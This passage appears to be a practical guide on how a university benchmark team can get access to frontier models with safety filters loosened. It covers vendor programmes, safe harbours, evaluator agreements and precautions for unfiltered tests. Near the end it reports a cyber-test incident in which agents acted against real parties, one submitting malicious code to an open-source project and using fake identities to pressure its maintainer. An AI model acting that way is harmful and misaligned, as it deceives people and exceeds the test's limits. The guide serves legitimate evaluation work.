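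The tier also determines which models become more permissive. In the Blue tier, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The university team would need the Red tier to test either newer model with looser filters.

After approval, the owner still has to enable Daybreak for a specific project, and each request to GPT-6.1 Terra must also include a setting that turns it on. If the team's script leaves out that setting, or uses OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, Terra applies its standard safeguards. An approved team could therefore run its whole benchmark without realising that the filters were on.

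Anthropic now covers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Its older help article on Opus 5 had left out Opus 5.5. Anthropic doesn't list any Fable model. If the team wants to see how Fable 5.2 handles hacking tasks without its usual cyber filters, Mythos 5.2 is probably the closest substitute, because it has the same underlying model.

### Whether benchmarking is an accepted use

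Neither company names benchmarking, which tests the model itself, as an accepted use. OpenAI intends Daybreak for defensive work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic limits its standard approval to security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and to independent bug hunting. Both companies have in mind someone who uses the model to test something else.

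Some evaluators have used the programmes for benchmarks anyway. Kassianik and colleagues repeated their hacking challenges after passing the first tier of OpenAI's verification. Sunglasses, a security company, reports in its public log, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, that Anthropic approved it in April 2026 and that it then published six evaluation runs on four Claude models. This is the company's own account, and it predates the current tiers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would approve the same work today.

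Whether a benchmark fits these programmes depends a good deal on its design. If an agent must break into a practice server that the team built, the team owns the target and can truthfully call the work authorised testing. A plain request for ransomware to extort a hospital has no authorised target. Anthropic prohibits extortion in every tier, as well as "any request with stated malicious intent", and teams deliberately write such intent into many safety benchmark prompts. The programmes may therefore help a team that measures hacking ability but do little for one that measures how often a model refuses criminal requests.

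A team that applies should state plainly that it wants to run a benchmark and publish the results. A vaguer application might be approved more easily, but the permission wouldn't cover the team's actual work. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that organisations whose main business isn't defence may not be eligible. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

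Approved users must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic can still block them. OpenAI warns that even after approval, a request may end in an error, a refusal or a switch to a fallback model. Anthropic's programme leaves the biology filters in place. It also requires data retention, which will trouble a team with a secret test set. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models are excluded from this requirement.

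Both companies can also withdraw access. Anthropic may narrow or end it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI temporarily revokes access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and the whole organisation loses access if it doesn't use safety identifiers. An organisation that can't wait out the seven-day restriction can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access sooner.

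### Trusted access for biology

The biology programmes are smaller and work more like contracts. OpenAI limits its special access programme for the life sciences to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the proposed use. Its models can give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, where knowledge could serve either medicine or weapons. The models still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

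The application form for OpenAI's Trusted Access Biology Program comes with an addendum to the customer's main contract. In the addendum, the customer vouches that the form is accurate, so a researcher will probably need to involve someone who can sign for the university.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Life Sciences Verification Program. Lavinda records that approval lasts a year for standard use and about six months for high-risk use. A team that wants to retest each new model would therefore have to renew once or twice a year.

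A biology benchmark faces much the same problem as a cyber benchmark. OpenAI designed its programme for researchers whose beneficial work keeps triggering filters. The programme might allow fuller answers to questions about ordinary laboratory methods, but prompts that ask for help with a weapon, which interest a safety team most, would stay blocked.

### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, the provider publishes a promise not to sue or suspend people who test its systems in good faith. Anyone who follows the stated rules can rely on that promise without applying.

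*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best-known proposal for AI, proposes that companies make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue good-faith researchers under US anti-hacking law or the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The technical commitment is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts. Researchers would test only the systems in scope, stay away from other people's data, report flaws promptly and withhold the details for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

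The proposal covers any model behaviour that a usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. This scope matters for benchmarks because safe harbours in early 2024 mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either could withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre and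 colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what led to them.

Their case for independent review is based on who gets access now. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes, and people without connections sometimes heard nothing back. Anthropic's labelling process formalises the same advantage, because only an employee can start it.

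Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National AI Research Resource decide which researchers to approve. Each organisation would use its own API keys and answer for any misuse traced to them. In social media research, the University of Michigan acted as this kind of intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. A company that didn't want to share these decisions could instead publish its criteria, respond within a fixed time and let independent reviewers examine suspensions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that delegation would achieve little if companies picked only a few partners or left out the more critical ones.

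Longpre and colleagues argue that a broad promise wouldn't shelter people who misuse the models, for example by asking for malware, and claim to be researchers when caught. The protection depends on people's conduct rather than on who they say they are. To benefit, researchers must have obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, and must be able to justify their actions afterwards, in court if necessary, which a criminal couldn't do.

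This is a good answer for the legal promise, because a court can examine the evidence before anyone benefits. It works less well for the technical promise, because if a provider leaves an account open while it decides whether the owner is honest, a dishonest owner can keep collecting answers. The authors accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty, and that someone may have to review a researcher in advance or at least after a suspension. Review in advance would deal with the objection, but it would bring back the application form that a safe harbour was supposed to remove.

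Neither promise would unblock a prompt, but the university team could send its whole set without worrying about its account.

Companies have since moved some way towards the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic now has an appeals process, where Longpre and colleagues had found none in 2024. But OpenAI's November 2026 ban on unsolicited safety testing makes it less clear what its safe harbour still protects. A team that intends to rely on the safe harbour should ask OpenAI which policy takes precedence.

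In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The standard covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls, so the university team would have to check each of its four providers separately.

### The request for a copyright exemption

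Researchers have also tried to get legal protection without the companies' consent. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company could argue that a jailbreak does this. Longpre and colleagues mention a 2023 petition for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Security researchers had won a similar exemption for their own work.

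The US Librarian of Congress refused the request in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office took the research seriously but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, through account suspensions and terms of service, rather than from section 1201. By that reasoning, the exemption would have done little for a benchmark team, because it would have removed one ground for a lawsuit but still let a provider close the team's account. The government reconsiders these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

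### Direct agreements, and matching a route to a need

A direct agreement is the last route and takes the most work. There is usually no public application form, and each provider decides whom it will talk to. Government institutes are in the best position. ITDigest reports that OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluations. The two sides negotiate terms that set what the evaluator can test and publish.

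Providers occasionally issue a standard invitation that falls between a programme and a contract. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to test unreleased models, including o3-mini, for safety research only. OpenAI could review their prompts and stop their access. Invited testers may still face the provider's filters, as the Spanish universities found with o3-mini.

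The university team can use different routes for different parts of its work. To compare the six services as customers use them, it needs permission to send the prompts but no change to the filters, and it makes sense to ask OpenRouter for approval first. Credits can pay for some of the work. The team could add a smaller study of hacking tasks on the OpenAI and Anthropic models if both companies accept it for trusted access. It should report that study separately, because the Google model and the smaller company's model would still have their ordinary filters. The team would need agreements with all four companies to run all 1,000 prompts on all six models without filters.

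| What the team needs | Route to try | What the route leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test all six models through one account | OpenRouter's approval | The filters stay on, and each provider can still cut off access |
| Money for replies from the OpenAI and Anthropic models | Researcher credits | The usage policies and filters apply in full |
| Protection for its Anthropic account | A label requested by an Anthropic employee | The classifiers probably stay on, and the other four models aren't covered |
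| Looser filters for hacking tasks on the OpenAI and Anthropic models | Daybreak Red and Red Team Access | Neither company names benchmarking as an accepted use, and openly malicious prompts remain off limits |
| Fuller answers on dual-use biology | OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes | OpenAI still blocks help with weapons, and Anthropic's approvals expire within a year |
| Protection from a lawsuit | Each provider's published safe harbour | The filters stay on, and some providers may have no safe harbour that covers this work |
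| Replies to all 1,000 prompts from all six models without filters | A direct agreement with each of the four companies | Any company can refuse, which would leave a gap in the comparison |

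## What a direct agreement authorises and forbids

A provider that lets the university team run all 1,000 prompts with the filters off takes on some risk and will want limits in return. Most agreements between evaluators and providers are unpublished, and no provider seems to have published a full contract for running a safety benchmark. The best-documented agreements date from autumn 2026 and cover embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. Anthropic has one with METR, and OpenAI has agreements with four organisations. The evaluators' summaries describe access, pay and publication. But even Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, one of the fullest, doesn't mention liability or early termination, so a benchmark team has to work out which terms it needs on those points from what would go wrong without them.

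Providers have their own reasons to sign direct agreements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. A public benchmark that ranks six models will confirm some companies' claims but make other companies look bad, so a provider may be less willing to help with it than with an assessment of its own model alone.

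### Tests, accounts and model versions

Permission for "safety research" is too vague to be much use. If a team gets approval for plain harmful requests and later adds jailbreak wordings, it may breach the usage policy again. The university team should state its subject areas, any jailbreak techniques, the number of repeats, whether the model will have tools, and any plans to train a grader on the replies.

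A provider wants a narrow list of authorised tests so that its staff can recognise the traffic, while an evaluator wants room to follow up surprises. OpenAI and METR found a workable compromise, according to the plan quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Their agreement has METR study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, but lets METR set its own priorities within that run. A benchmark agreement could similarly fix the models and subject areas and let the evaluator decide how to word the prompts.

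The agreement also has to specify which account the permission covers, since the providers' public documentation leaves this unclear. The team should ask for a named person at the provider who can lift an automatic ban. Otherwise, even with written permission to run the tests, it could wait a fortnight in the ordinary appeals queue.

The provider worries that somebody else will use the account. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. That key worked only for public models. A stolen key with the filters off would also give the thief unfiltered use of the model, so a provider can reasonably ask for frequent key changes, a spending cap and immediate notice of any theft.

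The agreement should identify each model version by exact name and date, since Mercor found that two releases of Claude Fable 5 with the same name scored quite differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting access to the same model lets other researchers repeat a test and makes it harder for a company to publicise only its best results. If a provider does not want to keep an old model running for one team, the team should at least ask for notice before the provider changes or withdraws a version.

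Early access to an unreleased model may produce no results that a benchmark can publish. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models, so its public reports will cover only released ones.

### Safeguards, reasoning and internals

"Safeguards off" can mean that the provider stops its classifiers from blocking requests, turns off fallback routing, or supplies a helpful-only model. A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

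A team that measures refusals should ask for the first two changes and keep the ordinary model, because a helpful-only version lacks the training whose effects the benchmark is meant to measure. A team that wants to know how much a model could teach someone about pathogens probably wants the helpful-only version. If the agreement says only "safeguards disabled", a team could use its whole quota testing the wrong version. Providers are understandably careful with helpful-only versions. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack.

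For many benchmarks, the most useful arrangement would be for the provider to keep the classifiers running without blocking anything and send the team the classifiers' verdicts. In the earlier example, 300 prompts were blocked, so the model's own unsafe rate could be anywhere between 7% and 37%. Suppose the team gets replies to those prompts, and 90 of them are unsafe. It can then report 7% for the service as customers use it and 16% for the model alone, both from the same run. It also learns that the model answers the other 210 flagged prompts safely without the filter.

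According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already given two government institutes, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, details of their safeguards, including classifier scores. A university team may find it harder to get the same data.

Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the working a model writes before its answer. They can help an evaluator tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it, and sometimes whether it suspected it was being tested. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces. The university team can calculate a refusal rate without traces, but it will know less about why the model refused. If the team gets traces, the agreement should specify whether its paper may quote them.

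Most benchmarks don't need access to a model's internals, although log-probabilities could help. These show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 4% of the time, a test that samples five replies will miss it about 82% of the time. Charnock and colleagues say that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate this kind of behaviour more directly and with fewer samples. They also say that providers hesitate to share them because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

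### The test set, the quota and the bill

If a provider trains on the 1,000 prompts, its next model may score well because it has seen the test. The agreement should forbid training on the prompts, the replies and the team's grades. This should apply to the classifiers that filter misuse as well as the main model, because a provider could otherwise tune them to the test prompts and improve its score without making real misuse harder.

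Providers want logs so they can investigate abuse. A team with a secret test set could accept some logging if the agreement sets a deletion date and limits who may read the prompts. Without these terms, the team has to assume its test set may leak and may need to write new prompts for the next round.

The agreement also needs a quota that covers the whole run, a rate limit, and a rule on whether blocked requests count toward these limits. A tight rate limit can leave evaluators with too few replies for a statistically sound result. The provider wants to cap usage because computing costs money and a large quota makes the account more attractive to thieves.

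In the published arrangements, the AI provider does not pay the evaluator but does supply resources. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

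Free computing is still a benefit, and a team that can't afford its next round without it has a reason to stay on good terms with the provider. The university team should disclose any such support, and the agreement should state that it doesn't depend on the results.

### Confidentiality and publication

A provider will want to keep details of its unreleased models and the workings of its filters secret, and the team will want to do the same with its prompts. The right to describe the agreement itself is easy to forget. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's consent to it as an essential part of the pilot. Without this right, the university team could publish a 16% unsafe rate but be unable to tell readers that the filters were off.

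Contracts may use the word "review" for different powers. A provider might only read the paper in advance, or it might be able to remove passages, delay publication or forbid it. A benchmark team can accept advance reading, a short delay and narrow redactions, but it shouldn't accept a veto, which would let the provider suppress every poor score.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how much a developer can redact. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other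 AI developers. Readers have METR's conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

METR published the second report, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under the same terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic probably didn't want to read that, so the redaction right evidently didn't stop METR from publishing an unwelcome judgement.

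METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted version. It also assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. A benchmark team could add a paragraph with a similar assessment to its paper.

Redaction should matter less for a benchmark than for an inside investigation, because the main result is a number calculated from a released model's replies. The agreement can say in advance that scores, methods and access conditions are never confidential. The provider could then redact little except dangerous replies and details of its filters. The agreement should also set a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the team may publish if the provider hasn't responded.

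### Dangerous findings, liability and termination

Suppose the team finds a jailbreak wording that gets usable instructions for a nerve agent out of five of its six models. It needs to know whom to tell at each company and how long to withhold the wording. It also needs permission to tell all of them. If the team found the wording while testing an OpenAI model under a strict confidentiality clause, a warning to Anthropic could breach its contract with OpenAI. An exception for urgent safety warnings would solve this. (An agent that attacks a real website during a test raises separate problems, which need rules of their own.)

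The team may also need another person to contact if its first contact ignores the warning. Transluce can take disagreements over its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. A university is unlikely to get direct access to the board, but it can reasonably ask for a second named contact outside the team that handles its account.

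The team wants a promise that the provider won't sue over tests it authorised. The provider will want the university to be liable for its own carelessness, such as letting a key be stolen or dangerous replies leak. The university's lawyers may well refuse to accept unlimited liability for that, so the researchers should involve them well before the negotiations end. If the agreement doesn't mention liability, the provider's ordinary terms probably apply, which weren't written for safety testing.

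A provider must be able to stop access immediately if someone steals the key or a test becomes dangerous. The team can accept this if the agreement lists the permitted reasons and lets the team keep and publish the data it has already collected. Otherwise, a provider that expects a bad score could end the project before the team has anything to publish.

No termination clause protects a team from a provider that declines to work with it again. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he fears that nobody will invite him back. The published pilots leave room for this pressure. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating that assessment while it writes its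 first report. This doesn't show that Transluce will soften its findings, but an agreement covering several rounds would reduce the temptation. A benchmark team that plans to test every new model has even more reason to ask for such an agreement.

### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under EU law, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the term more concrete. Their proposal separately considers access to the model, information about it and time for the evaluation. Each level includes what the level below offers.

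| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and replies, reasoning traces, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, and a way to turn classifiers off | Training on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities and classifier verdicts | Full access to the model's internal activity and to the classifiers, and freedom to design the training objective |
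| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, and the design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations and detailed evaluation methods | Dataset breakdowns, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No set increase | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, where a release decision depends on the result |

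Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box" access because evaluators can't look inside the model, but it offers far more than a customer gets. The university team's ordinary accounts fall below the scale, since Charnock and colleagues treat testing of the commercial product as no external access before release. If the providers whitelist the team and turn off their classifiers, the team gets one important part of AL1 but probably still lacks the helpful-only versions, the training snapshots and most of the information. If it also receives classifier verdicts, it has one item from AL2. The team's paper should therefore list exactly what access the team had instead of claiming a level.

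The model access in AL1 is enough for a benchmark that measures how often 1,000 fixed prompts produce harmful replies. A higher access level is more useful when evaluators need to look inside the model for hidden abilities and backdoors that ordinary prompts can miss.

The levels are also rather rough. AL1 is supposed to provide "minimal information", yet it includes the design of the filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial information. Charnock and colleagues relied on public accounts of what companies had provided, and they acknowledge that actual access may differ. They think companies could offer AL2 now, but practice has sometimes fallen short even of AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

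### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic explains the reasoning behind its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. So it shows the material to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing the most capable models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

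Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance. It also decides whether a passage falls within those categories, so the limits on redaction depend a good deal on its restraint.

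The redaction terms for the November assessment of AI research at Anthropic covered any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories mentioned in Anthropic's October announcement. METR's work on that assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny, so it may have started under older terms. METR's next report should show more clearly how narrow the new categories are.

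METR's assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. A university benchmark is more likely to get those terms than terms like METR's.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

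A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own agreed scope.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, followed by a planned test of its monitoring |
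| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, published some of the more detailed terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

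OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This publication term would suit a benchmark team well, because the provider gives up almost nothing by accepting it and then has a reason not to refuse requests lightly.

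On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, approves of the four choices and expects valuable work from them, but argues that the programme doesn't meet that pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

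Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

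OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are a fair defence of the pilot's value, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, which supports the critics on that point.

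### The Forum's conditions and the EU Code

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, appeared on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the letter's five conditions than OpenAI's, mainly because of the difference in access.

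| The letter's condition | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Other evaluators take part, with less access | Four organisations with different tasks |
| Openness about methods and terms, with narrow, time-limited redactions | Anthropic decides what falls within the agreed categories | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
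| Protection from retaliation, with secure funding | Anthropic plans a proposal on government support, including funding, by 15 December | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to agreed scopes |

The Forum had already issued a general standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, and it recommends that they receive information such as system prompts, internal evaluation results and known weaknesses. Bak-Coleman criticises its conflict-of-interest rules, arguing that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor but aren't expressly barred from being controlled by one. If he is right, following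 AEF-1 doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent. The standard is still useful for reporting the conditions of a test, as Transluce plans to do, and a benchmark team could use it the same way without any provider's permission.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for access equivalent to an employee's, not just better terms for testing finished models. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models may recognise a test. The pilot Apollo accepted in November offers less access than the paper calls for. The argument is convincing for models that might escape their developers' control. It matters less for the university team, which wants to know what harmful help people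 can get from a released model and can find out by testing that model.

If a company has signed the EU Code, evaluators have some rights that don't depend on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their reasoning traces, for monitoring after a model's release. Signatories are also asked not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service and following the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. Signatories also agree not to train on evaluators' test prompts without permission.

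These provisions cover much of what a benchmark team needs, including model versions, safeguards, training use and protection from lawsuits. They apply to evaluations of systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, so they may not cover a benchmark's section on ordinary fraud. Companies also have some say in which evaluators qualify. A team that asks an EU signatory for an agreement should still cite the Code in its first email, because the company has already agreed in principle to what the team is requesting.

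### A checklist for a benchmark team

The team probably won't get every term from all four providers. It should insist on the rights to publish its scores and to describe the test conditions, since the other terms aren't worth much without those rights. In the table, "Documented" means a similar term appears in a published agreement, an account of one, or the EU Code. "Inferred" means the term is based on the problems it would prevent.

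| Term | What to ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tests | A list of subject areas, jailbreak techniques, repeats and tools, with freedom to change prompts within it | Fixed scope with free priorities documented for METR at OpenAI |
| Accounts | The exact organisation or project covered, and a person who can lift a ban | Inferred |
| Model versions | Dated versions, and notice of changes and retirements | Inferred |
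| Safeguards | Which classifiers stop blocking, whether fallback is off, and whether the model is the ordinary one; classifier verdicts if possible | Sharing of classifier scores documented for government institutes; the rest inferred |
| Reasoning traces | Access, and permission to quote them | Access documented for METR and Transluce; quotation inferred |
| Test data | No training of models or classifiers on it, a deletion date, and a short list of readers | Limits on model training documented in the EU Code; the rest inferred |
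| Quota and payment | Enough requests for the whole run, and support that doesn't depend on results | Free computing without payment documented for METR and Transluce; quota inferred |
| Confidentiality | The right to publish the terms and any refused requests | Documented for Transluce |
| Publication | No veto, scores never confidential, and a deadline for the provider's comments | Lack of a veto documented for METR at Anthropic; the rest inferred |
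| Dangerous findings | Two named contacts, a disclosure period, and freedom to warn other companies | Inferred |
| Liability | No lawsuits over authorised tests, and a cap on what the university owes | Ban on retaliation documented in the EU Code; cap inferred |
| Termination | Listed reasons, and the right to keep and publish data already collected | Inferred |

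## Running tests with safeguards removed

If a provider signs an agreement with the university team and turns off its classifiers for the team's account, the classifiers will no longer interfere with the benchmark, but they will also stop protecting people who have nothing to do with it. The provider will no longer block someone who steals the team's key, or an agent that starts attacking a stranger's server, so the team's own set-up must block them.

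The work this takes depends on the kind of test. The team's 1,000 prompts form a static question-and-answer benchmark. The model can only return text, which does no harm until somebody uses it. The team's smaller study of hacking tasks uses agents, which may be able to reach other people's computers. All the incidents described below involved agents.

### Preparing a question-and-answer test

For the 1,000 prompts, the main danger is that somebody steals the key or the replies. The team should run the test from a separate account, or from a separate project if the provider can limit the permission to a single project. This keeps students' ordinary work away from the unfiltered model and lets the team cut off access without interrupting anyone else. Each tester should have a named login and their own key, so that the team can tell from the logs who sent each prompt. The keys should expire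 when the run ends.

A spending limit reduces the damage from a theft. If the team expects to spend $1,000 on its 10,000 OpenAI replies, a limit of $1,200 leaves room for retries. A thief who gets in near the end of the run can then buy at most about 2,000 replies.

If 16% of all 30,000 replies were unsafe, as with the single model in the earlier example, the team would have 4,800 unsafe replies to store. It should encrypt them, keep them off shared drives and give access only to the people who grade them. Grading them automatically with another company's model could easily leak them, because that company may keep a copy in its logs. Its filters may also block the replies.

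The team's named contact at the provider also has to be reachable during the run. A team in Europe that starts at nine in the morning may have to wait until evening for a reply from California, so it's worth agreeing on the hours in advance. To stop a static test, the team only has to end the script and revoke the key. Any named user should be able to do both without asking permission.

### UK AISI's test of July 2026

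Agent tests can go wrong in ways that revoking a key doesn't fix. The best-documented case is a cyber test at UK AISI. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practice attacks). Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. UK AISI had turned on internet access, partly to let agents download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, which it can do as a trusted testing partner.

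In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in a single run. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unconnected with the test, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

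On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. UK AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself, so it caught the activity through general security monitoring. A live monitor might have caught it up to three days earlier, while a faster stop procedure would have changed little.

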